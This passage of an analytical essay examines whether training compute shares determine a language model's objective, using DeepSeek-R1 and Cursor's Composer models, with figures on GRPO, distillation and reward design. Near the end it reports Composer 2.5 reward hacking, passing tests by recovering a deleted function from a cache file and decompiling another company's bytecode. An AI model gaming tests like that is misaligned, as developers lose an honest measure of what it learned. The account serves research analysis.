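OpenAI hasn't published how it divided o1's compute, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has published figures for R1, a similar model that it released with open weights in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training, and the supplement to the version in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives the cost. Pretraining took most of the compute, so premise 3 is true of R1. R1 is more useful for testing an assumption behind the argument from compute, that a training stage's loss function tells us what the stage trains the model to do. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on the same kind of worked answers that went into R1, using only the next-token loss.

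### The compute split

R1 and an experimental model called R1-Zero both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 H800 GPU-hours, and that extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000. During pretraining, the model also predicted tokens beyond the next one, so premise 2 is only roughly true here. The other figures come from the Nature supplement.

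| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | 2,783,000 | 95.0% |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.4% |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | 1.4% |

Post-training therefore took about 5% of the GPU-hours, and not all of that was reinforcement learning.

Before DeepSeek disclosed these hours, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimated that pretraining took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>, or about a sixth of the total. The estimate assumed 8,000 updates, each using 64 answers to each of 1,024 questions, with about 4,000 tokens per answer. Epoch AI took the 64 and the 1,024 from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them the biggest source of uncertainty. DeepSeek later disclosed that it had run 10,400 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers per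 update instead of 65,536. With these numbers and Epoch AI's other assumptions, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning comes to 6.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or about 0.2% of the total.

Reinforcement learning's share of the FLOP is much smaller than its share of GPU-hours because GPUs do less arithmetic per hour when a model writes its answers one token at a time. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that GPUs reach 5 to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% in pretraining. DeepSeek's figures would imply only about 1% of peak speed for R1-Zero, so the average of 4,000 tokens per answer may be too low. At 10,000 tokens per answer, reinforcement learning would still account for only about 0.5% of the FLOP.

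Epoch AI's dollar estimate was much closer, because it assumed both too much arithmetic and too high a speed, and these errors partly offset each other. Epoch AI estimated about $1 million for everything after pretraining, and DeepSeek reported $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds that the base model cost about $6 million. Pretraining took the largest share by all these measures.

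### How R1-Zero learned from groups of answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RLVR and no supervised fine-tuning. A short template told the model to write out its reasoning before its answer and to mark where each began and ended. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then repeated four steps:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program scored each answer. For a maths problem, it compared the final result with the known solution and gave 1 or 0. For a programming problem, it ran tests. It also gave a score for following the template.
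3. The algorithm worked out each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward was above or below the average for the group.
4. An update made answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

This procedure scored only the result and the format, not the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that large-scale training exploits their flaws.

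For a group of G answers with rewards r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of answer i is:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the question is how many multiples of 7 there are between 1 and 100, and the group has only four answers, all in the right format. Their format scores are equal, so they cancel out. If one answer is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

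| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 15 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 13 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 0 | −0.58 |

If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A correct answer therefore has the most effect on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

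Write o<sub>1</sub> to o<sub>4</sub> for the full text of the four answers, including the reasoning. Leaving out the KL penalty, and assuming the model has not changed since it wrote them, the update moves the parameters in this direction:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left[1.73\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_1) - 0.58\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_2) - 0.58\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_3) - 0.58\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_4)\right]$$

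Each answer's gradient is the one next-token training would use if the answer were a document in the corpus. This kind of reinforcement learning is in effect next-token training on the correct answer and the reverse on the wrong ones. It differs from pretraining in where the text comes from and in the number that multiplies each gradient.

DeepSeek also used a KL penalty, but a much weaker one than InstructGPT's. Its coefficient β was 0.001, and every 400 updates DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. This weakens one of the reasons for expecting pretraining's influence to last. With a fixed reference model, more training only brings the model closer to the same optimum. If the reference moves, and the model reaches the optimum each time before it does, then after n rounds:

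$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{n\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The reward's weight relative to the base model grows with n, so the amount of reinforcement learning matters in this setting. R1-Zero's 10,400 updates allow for 26 rounds. The base model still has influence, because two answers with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other however large n becomes. Real training falls well short of these optima, so the formula gives only the direction of the effect.

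### What changed in R1-Zero

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the human average. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. On the hardest problems in MATH, another problem set, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The responses also became much longer. Part of this growth came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at update 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped. But length had already been rising steadily. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common over the whole run. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after 8,000. DeepSeek did not directly reward the model for writing longer responses or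 reconsidering its work. Presumably, answers in which the model checked its work were correct more often, so the updates reinforced checking as well as correct answers.

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. Both languages are common in V3-Base's training text, but few documents switch between them halfway through a proof, so the mixing would be odd in a model that was only continuing text. R1-Zero's reward didn't penalize it. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. It tested this addition on one of its smaller models and found that language consistency declined steadily without it and held steady with it. Maths scores were about the same either way, and programming scores were slightly lower with the added reward. The mixing may therefore have been mostly harmless drift that the original reward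 didn't correct, rather than something that helped the model solve problems.

Abilities that the reward didn't measure changed less, or got worse. From V3-Base to R1-Zero, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 87.1 to 88.8, while the score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 58.6 to 46.6. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. R1-Zero's gains therefore depended on a strong base model, whether or not reinforcement learning added new abilities.

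### Next-token training on selected answers

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand cleaned-up examples of reasoning and then ran reinforcement learning. This intermediate model wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. It then fine-tuned the original V3-Base on all 800,000 examples and ran a last round of reinforcement learning to produce R1.

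Just before that last round, the model scored 78.1% on AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Both started from V3-Base, but R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while the second model learned through next-token training on solutions that a reward-trained model wrote. The final round of reinforcement learning raised the second model's score only to 79.8%.

R1's history also makes its compute share ambiguous. The 101,000 GPU-hours spent training R1-Zero did not change R1's parameters, and R1-Zero influenced R1 only through the text it contributed to R1's training examples. If we exclude those hours and the data creation, R1's post-training share falls from 5% to about 1.5%.

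DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the 800,000 examples, with two or three passes over the data and no reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, with more than 10,000 reinforcement learning updates.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
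| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model did better on all four tests and probably needed less compute. Reinforcement learning used over 5 million answers, which the model had to generate as well as learn from. If those answers were about as long as the distillation examples, reinforcement learning took roughly three to four times as much compute. The distilled model also wasn't just repeating solutions it had seen, since DeepSeek took its maths prompts from competitions before 2023 and removed text that overlapped with the tests. That filter can miss paraphrases. DeepSeek also had no control over Qwen's pretraining data, but both versions of Qwen2.5-32B would have benefited equally from any overlap there.

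It may seem strange that a loss which never mentions correctness could produce a model that gives correct answers. Let π<sub>T</sub> be the teacher's distribution over answers to a question. Keeping only the correct ones gives a new distribution q:

$$q(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_T(y)\,/\,\pi_T(\text{correct}) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Without the division by length, the student's average next-token loss on these answers is:

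$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

H(q) is the entropy of q and doesn't depend on the student, so the loss is lowest when the student's distribution equals q. If the teacher solves a problem 60% of the time, the best possible predictor of the filtered text solves it 100% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can have the same optimum. Suppose developers reward the teacher with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and use the original teacher as the reference model. The optimum is then proportional to π<sub>T</sub>(y)e<sup>r(y)/β</sup>. As β approaches zero, the probability of wrong answers goes to zero and correct answers keep their relative odds, which gives q again. Two training runs with different losses can therefore have the same optimal behaviour, but they may still produce different models, because real training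 doesn't reach the optimum and the two methods make different errors.

An advocate of the "predictor" label can reply that the distilled model is still a predictor, only of a reward-trained model's text instead of the web's. This is true in the training sense. In the objective sense, the model could be aiming either to predict the teacher or to answer correctly, and the training data can't distinguish the two because the teacher's answers to the filtered problems are also the correct ones. Hubinger's maze has the same structure, with doors that are always red. Testing the student on problems that the teacher reliably gets wrong would help somewhat. Repeating the teacher's wrong answers would fit both possibilities, since a student that had learned the teacher's methods would share its weaknesses. But if the student often got those problems right, it would be hard to describe it as simply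 predicting the teacher.

The advocate could also count the teacher's reinforcement learning as part of the student's compute. But six students learned from the same examples, and there is no obvious way to divide the teacher's compute among them. The same rule would apply to V3-Base. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. The count would then have to include some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, and nobody outside OpenAI could say how much.

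Such answers could also have taught V3-Base to reason at length before R1-Zero's training began. DeepSeek checked this by running reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary assistant version of Qwen2-Math-7B. Text from o1-style models is therefore probably not necessary for this kind of learning, though it may have helped V3-Base.

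Distillation refutes the idea that a model trained with only the next-token loss has been trained only to predict ordinary text. It doesn't refute premise 4 by itself, because pretraining on ordinary text still took most of the distilled Qwen model's compute. A cleaner case would be a student that started from random parameters and trained only on a reward-trained teacher's solutions. All of its compute would go to next-token prediction, and all of its training text would come from a model shaped by reinforcement learning.

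### Reinforcement learning that rewards prediction

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) proposes using reinforcement learning to train a model to predict the next token. The model sees the beginning of an ordinary text, writes its reasoning and then guesses the next token. It does this several times, and each guess earns a positive reward if it matches the actual token and zero otherwise. The procedure resembles R1-Zero's, except that the correct answers come from the rest of the document.

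The reward changes what good prediction means, so it isn't quite right to count all of this compute as either reinforcement learning, based on the training method, or next-token prediction, based on the task. Suppose a text reads "She drank a cup of", and in similar documents the next token is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. In ordinary pretraining, a model gets the lowest loss by assigning exactly those probabilities. With a reward of 1 for a match, a model that guesses "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, while a model that always guesses "tea" gets 0.70. This reward therefore favours the single best guess and doesn't reward the model for expressing how uncertain that guess is.

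*RLP* (2025) uses a reward closer to the pretraining loss. The model writes some short reasoning before each token, and the reward is how much this raises the log-probability of the actual token, compared with a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't reason. Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a reward of 0.92. Like the pretraining loss, this reward penalises overconfidence. In the example above, reasoning that moved "tea" from 70% to 99% would get an average reward of −0.78. RLP is a form of reinforcement learning, but it rewards the calibrated forecasting that makes "predictor" an informative description of a base model.

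Developers can also adjust the prediction loss to suit later reinforcement learning. *Diversity or Precision?* treats next-token prediction as setting the starting point for that stage, and adds reward-like terms to the pretraining loss. It found that a base model that concentrated its probability on fewer tokens was a better starting point for learning to reason than one that spread it widely. Such a run still trains the model to predict the next token, but the developers choose the exact form of the loss with a later reward in mind.

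The table separates the training method from what the data or the reward selects for.

| Training | Method | What it selects for |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Prediction loss | Matching web pages and e-books |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | Correct answers in the right format |
| Distilled Qwen2.5-32B | Next-token loss | Matching solutions that passed a check |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | Reinforcement learning | Correct guesses of the next token |

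Someone who argues from compute could accept all this and count compute by the last column instead of by the method. Fine-tuning on the 600,000 checked solutions would then count towards solving problems, and Reinforcement Pre-Training would count towards prediction. This version of the argument is better, and it still gives pretraining by far the largest share of R1's training compute.

Counting DeepSeek's 600,000 filtered solutions towards solving problems makes the share much harder to calculate, because ordinary pretraining text has also been through selection. V3-Base's corpus contained a lot of mathematics and code. Textbook writers check their worked solutions before printing them, and programmers usually fix code that fails its tests before they publish it. Next-token training on such text also favours correct answers, for much the same reason that training on the filtered solutions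 does. It is hard to see why a chapter of worked examples should then count only towards prediction, and a training log doesn't record how much of the corpus was of that kind.

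## Cursor's Composer models, where post-training took most of the compute

Pretraining took about 95% of the GPU-hours behind DeepSeek-R1. Cursor, whose code editor lets language models write and change software, reports a very different split for its Composer models. It started from base models that other developers had pretrained and says it then spent more compute on further training than they had spent on pretraining. (SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build in November.)

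If Cursor's figures are right, premise 3 is false for these models, and the argument from compute doesn't show that they are next-token predictors. Anyone who accepts premise 4 would have to say that these models have the objective of their reinforcement learning instead. Few people who call language models "just" predictors seem likely to make an exception for these models, which suggests that premise 4 isn't their real reason for the claim.

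### Cursor's figures

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled reinforcement learning by a factor of 20 on the pretrained model behind Composer 1, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model did. Post-training's share of the total could therefore be 51% or 80%. Outsiders can't easily narrow it down because Cursor did not name the base model when it launched Composer 1. The programmer Simon Willison found a Cursor researcher evasive about whether the company had fine-tuned an existing open model.

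Users discovered that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, as saying that only about a quarter of the compute went into the base. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that for Composer 2.5, which started from the same base, 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL".

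| Model | Released | Base model | Cursor's claim about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Same as Composer 1, not named | More in post-training than in pretraining |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | About 75% from Cursor's training |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 85% from Cursor's training |

The last two claims are consistent. If Kimi K2.5 took one unit of compute, Cursor's own training took about 3 units for Composer 2 and 5.7 for Composer 2.5, slightly less than twice as much. But no outsider has checked either number, and Robinson gave his while Cursor was facing criticism for not crediting Moonshot, so the company had a reason to emphasise its own share. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot confirmed that Cursor added continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training" but did not give proportions.

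### What the 85% includes

The 85% includes continued pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from deeplearning.ai, says Composer 2.5 followed Composer 2's recipe, which begins with continued pretraining on a large body of code. That stage uses the next-token loss, so in the argument from compute it belongs with Moonshot's pretraining.

Cursor has not said how much of the 85% went to continued pretraining. If it was more than 35 percentage points, next-token training would still have taken most of the total compute. For Composer 2, continued pretraining would need more than 25 of the 75 points, or a third of Cursor's own compute. So premise 3 could still be true of both models if we restate it in terms of next-token training.

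Composer 1.5 is probably a purer case. According to eWeek, Cursor said its first continued pretraining run was for Composer 2, so Composer 1.5's post-training was presumably mostly reinforcement learning.

Composer 2.5's reinforcement-learning stage also had a second loss. A single score for a rollout of hundreds of thousands of tokens gives little information about one bad step, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor therefore inserted a hint at that step, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded the model's probabilities with the hint in context. It then trained the model to bring its probabilities without the hint closer to the recorded ones. This self-distillation matches next-token probabilities, but its target is neither an existing text nor a reward, so it fits poorly as either text prediction or reward maximization.

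### Hardware time and operations

Cursor doesn't say whether its percentages refer to operations, hardware time or money. Write h for the share of GPU-hours that went to reinforcement learning, and u<sub>RL</sub> and u<sub>pre</sub> for utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the GPUs reached in each stage. If the hardware is the same, reinforcement learning's share of the FLOP is:

$$f = \frac{h\,u_{\text{RL}}}{h\,u_{\text{RL}} + (1-h)\,u_{\text{pre}}}$$

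If a run splits its GPU-hours equally between pretraining at 30% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%, reinforcement learning's share of the operations, f, is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%.

These utilisation figures are uncertain. The ranges used for R1 come from Epoch AI's article on R&D spending, where the assumed utilisation for reinforcement learning is 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. The table treats Cursor's percentages as shares of GPU-hours. It also counts all of Cursor's training as reinforcement learning, to give reinforcement learning the largest possible share.

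| Share of GPU-hours | FLOP share at 30% and 10% utilisation | At 35% and 5% | At 15% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 57% |
| 75% (Composer 2) | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 85% (Composer 2.5) | 65% | 45% | 88% |

The first utilisation figure in each heading is for pretraining. Under the middle assumption, pretraining took most of the FLOP for both models. If Cursor's 85% was already a share of FLOP, its training took an even larger share of the GPU-hours, about 94% at 30% and 10% utilisation.

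The FLOP count also depends on what developers include. Each rollout token takes roughly 8 FLOP per parameter, including 2 to generate it, which don't update the model. If Cursor's 85% was all reinforcement learning and was measured in FLOP, leaving out generation lowers the share to 81%. There is a decent case for leaving it out, because people wrote most of the pretraining text and nobody counts their effort in the pretraining total. The case for including it is that the model has to generate rollouts before it can learn from them.

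Some of the remaining three-quarters of the compute also updates the model very little. As with R1, the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward. Cursor says Composer began to solve most of its training problems, so the company kept selecting and creating harder ones.

If the 85% is a share of FLOP and all of it was reinforcement learning, the rule of thumb implies 4.25 rollout tokens for every token of Kimi K2.5's pretraining. Even for a pretraining corpus of 5 trillion tokens, the bottom of the usual range, that is 21 trillion rollout tokens, or over 100 million rollouts of 200,000 tokens each, which seems like a lot. The real number would be smaller, because the rule leaves out the compute needed to relate each token to earlier ones, which is considerable in long rollouts. Still, the estimate is some reason to suspect that continued pretraining took a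 good part of the 85%, or that the 85% is a share of something other than FLOP.

### Inherited models and experiments

Kimi K2.5 was itself a continuation of an earlier model, Kimi K2. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart from Cursor in which the two Kimi models contributed 7.5% of the compute each and Cursor's own work contributed the other 85%. This account is second-hand, but it illustrates a problem with dividing compute by company rather than by training objective. Some of Cursor's 85% went to next-token prediction, and if Moonshot had already used reinforcement learning on the checkpoint it released, the inherited 15% includes some reinforcement learning.

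Training data from other models causes the same difficulty here as distillation did for R1. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) asks whether a small model's total should include the compute behind a larger model that wrote some of its training data. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and it uses earlier Composer versions to set up and check training environments. Generating those tasks and running the earlier versions takes compute, but doesn't update the new model's parameters.

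Experiments are a larger omission. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies. Most of the rest went to tests, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Leaving experiments out makes sense for premise 4, because they didn't optimise the finished network. But an experiment that leads developers to change the reward could easily affect the finished model more than another week of training would.

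### Other developers

Few companies publish enough to calculate post-training's share of compute. OpenAI hasn't for o1, and the figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI says that until recently most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. It illustrates this with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training for GPT-4.5. It estimates that newer reasoning methods could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. In this example, post-training's share rises from 1% to 9% although spending on it stays the same.

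xAI's claims about Grok 4 (2025) are the nearest to Cursor's. xAI says that it used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs for the model's reinforcement learning, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* describes this as training "at pretraining scale". That sounds like a share near half, but it isn't a measurement. The other reports compare Grok 4 with different things. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the model used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. R&D World attributes to xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba the claim that it used ten times as much as any rival.

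Elon Musk also said, in the same R&D World report, that training grew tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If total compute and reinforcement learning both grew tenfold, reinforcement learning had the same share in both models, which makes it hard to see Grok 4 as a turning point. Musk may have meant only reinforcement learning. None of these claims includes reinforcement learning's share of total compute.

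Cursor may eventually provide a better case. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* says the company is training its next model from scratch, with 10 to 20 times the compute of its earlier ones. One developer will then have the records for every stage of a model's training.

### How Cursor trained Composer 2

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) by the Cursor Research Team describes the training stages in detail but does not give the compute split between them. In continued pretraining, Cursor spent most of the compute on code in sequences of 32,000 tokens, then trained on sequences of up to 256,000, and finished with a short period of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks.

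For reinforcement learning, Cursor put the model in copies of real software projects with the tools that Cursor's users have. The model attempted each problem several times, reading and editing files and running commands, and the algorithm compared the results. When an attempt became too long for the model to read at once, the model wrote a summary and continued from it. Every token it wrote received the reward for the final result, so training reinforced summaries that preserved useful details even though nothing scored them separately.

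The reward covered correct code, brevity and good engineering practice, as well as coding style and communication. Cursor subtracted points for poor tool use, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also subtracted a penalty for effort:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, going from 0 to 3 units of effort raises the penalty by 2 points, while going from 99 to 102 raises it by 0.3. The penalty therefore pushes the model strongly to finish easy tasks quickly, but only weakly to cut short a task that has already taken a long time.

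Cursor's algorithm resembles the GRPO method that DeepSeek used for R1, but it doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose all four rollouts in a group are correct, but one loses 0.01 points for an unfinished list. Dividing by the standard deviation would give that rollout an advantage of −1.73, equal in size and opposite in sign to that of the one correct answer in the earlier R1 example. The model would then learn from a trivial lapse as if it were a failure. Without the division, the advantage is only −0.0075.

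Cursor also changed the reward during training, occasionally adding rewards to correct habits the model had developed, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. So even if a model did get its objective from the stage with the most compute, that stage would not supply a single objective here.

As in InstructGPT's training, Cursor penalised KL divergence from a reference model. Training has to estimate this quantity from samples. For a text x drawn from a distribution q, let r be p(x)/q(x), where p is the other distribution. Two common estimators are:

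$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_3 = (r-1) - \log r$$

Both k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>3</sub> average to the KL divergence, because r − 1 averages to zero under q. When the distributions are close, k<sub>3</sub> varies less from sample to sample than k<sub>1</sub>. But if a sample is 1,000 times as likely under p as under q, k<sub>1</sub> is −6.9 and k<sub>3</sub> is 992, so one rare text can dominate the k<sub>3</sub> estimate. Cursor used k<sub>1</sub> for this reason.

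The *Composer 2 Technical Report* doesn't give the weight of the penalty or identify the reference model. Both matter more than the compute share for judging how much of Kimi K2.5 remains. Extra reinforcement learning would keep moving the optimum away from the base model only if Cursor updated the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did.

### Next-token loss and later reward

Cursor tested whether better prediction before reinforcement learning leads to better results after it. It gave three copies of a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, different amounts of continued pretraining. Each copy then went through the same small fine-tuning stage and the same reinforcement-learning run. Copies with lower next-token loss after fine-tuning had higher reward after a fixed number of reinforcement-learning steps.

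This is good evidence that next-token training still contributes to a model whose last training stage rewards something else. It doesn't show that a low loss caused the high reward, since the copy with the lowest loss was also trained on the most code and so had learned more about programming. Three data points are also too few to tell much about the shape of the relationship.

The result doesn't settle what the finished network's computation is for. A defender of the label "predictor" can say that reinforcement learning depended on how well the model predicted code, while a critic can say that Cursor lowered the loss to get a higher reward later, so prediction was a means to another end. Both statements are true, but only of the training.

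Loss was also only one of Cursor's criteria when it chose a base model:

| Base model | Coding knowledge | State-tracking error | Total loss on Cursor's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

State tracking means reconstructing a file after many edits. Lower numbers are better in the last two columns. DeepSeek V3.2 predicted Cursor's code best, with a loss about 15% below Kimi K2.5's, but Cursor chose Kimi for its general performance and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor relied on the base model for knowledge and planned to train agentic skill itself, so it deliberately ignored the base models' scores as coding agents, since those abilities can change drastically during reinforcement learning.

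### Whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions

Reinforcement learning could take most of the compute and still only raise the probability of successful solutions the model could already produce, sometimes at the expense of variety. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes this kind of view to several studies, including *Does reinforcement learning really incentivize reasoning capacity in LLMs beyond the base model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

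The usual test compares a model's average score with its best-of-K score, which counts the best of K attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in K attempts with probability:

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

Suppose there are two problems, and training makes the model much better at the first while it nearly abandons the approach that worked on the second:

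| Problem | Single attempt, before | Single attempt, after | Best of 100, before | Best of 100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 5% | 0.1% | 99% | 10% |
| Average | 17.5% | 45% | 99.7% | 55% |

The average more than doubles while the best-of-100 score falls by almost half. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* reported that RLVR made some of a base model's correct solutions less probable, which could cause such losses.

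Composer 2's average and best-of-K scores both rose throughout reinforcement learning, on held-out problems and on tasks from CursorBench, the company's own benchmark. Cursor concludes that reinforcement learning was "not merely reweighting a fixed pool of reasoning paths" in this setting. The result is evidence against a trade-off between average performance and variety, but it doesn't establish Cursor's conclusion, because reweighting can also raise a best-of-K score. If training raises the chance of a known solution from 0.1% to 10%, the best-of-10 score rises from 1% to 65%, even though the starting model could already have found that solution in a few thousand attempts. To rule this out, Cursor would need to use a K large enough for the starting model to find its rare solutions.

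The distinction between reweighting and novelty is less useful for long tasks. Suppose a programming task needs 200 correct decisions in a row. A model that gets each one right 90% of the time completes the task about 7 times in 10 billion attempts. At 99.5% per decision, it succeeds 37% of the time. The correct decision was already the model's usual choice at every step, so training only mildly reweighted each one, but the complete solution is new for practical purposes. Researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same kind of training depending on whether they study short maths answers or long sessions in a codebase.

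This dispute does not depend on the share of compute. If Yue and colleagues are right about Composer, 85% of the compute went mainly into selecting among solutions the model had learned with the other 15%. If Cursor is right, reinforcement learning added solutions, but a model can learn new solutions without acquiring a new objective.

### Crossing 50%

According to premise 4, a model's objective changes when reinforcement learning takes more compute than pretraining. Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 allow a rough test because they share a pretrained model. If Composer 1.5's post-training was nearly all reinforcement learning and took only slightly more compute than pretraining, then reinforcement learning took about 5% of Composer 1's training compute, since Composer 1 had a twentieth as much of it. The scores below come from the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, where all four models ran with Cursor's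 own tools.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

The move from about 5% to over 50% brought gains of 6 to 9 points. Cursor describes continued, predictable improvement as it scaled reinforcement learning, largest on hard problems, and reports no jump. The step from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 was larger but uneven, with a gain of 25 points on CursorBench, whose tasks come from Cursor's engineers, and under 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Moonshot reports 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual when it runs Kimi K2.5 with its own tools, which would leave almost no gain. The same compute split can therefore accompany a large change in one kind of behaviour and a small change in another.

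Composer 2.5 sometimes behaved in ways that suit the word "reward" better than "prediction". In one kind of training task, Cursor removed a feature from a program and rewarded the model for restoring it well enough to pass the tests. Once, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct another company's programming interface. These were sensible ways to pass the tests, but they gave the model little practice at the intended skill. However, a model can evidently exploit a reward even when reinforcement learning isn't the majority of its training compute. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because models exploit their flaws during large-scale training, and reinforcement learning took far less than half of R1's training compute.

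Coding scores are also a poor way to detect a change of objective. No published test tracks Composer's loss on ordinary prose, its calibration or its preference for probable answers during training, although these are the properties that differed between base models and assistants in earlier cases. Cursor could measure them on copies of the model saved at regular intervals. A sharp change around 50% would be the first real support for premise 4.

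One reason to expect no sharp change in a model's objective when reinforcement learning overtakes pretraining in compute is that the crossover point depends on the unit. If pretraining runs at 30% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%, reinforcement learning overtakes pretraining in GPU-hours once it has run for as long, but in FLOP only after it has run three times as long. Between those points, the same network would be a reward maximiser if compute is measured in GPU-hours and a predictor if it is measured in FLOP.

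## Changes to the weights and information supplied by each stage

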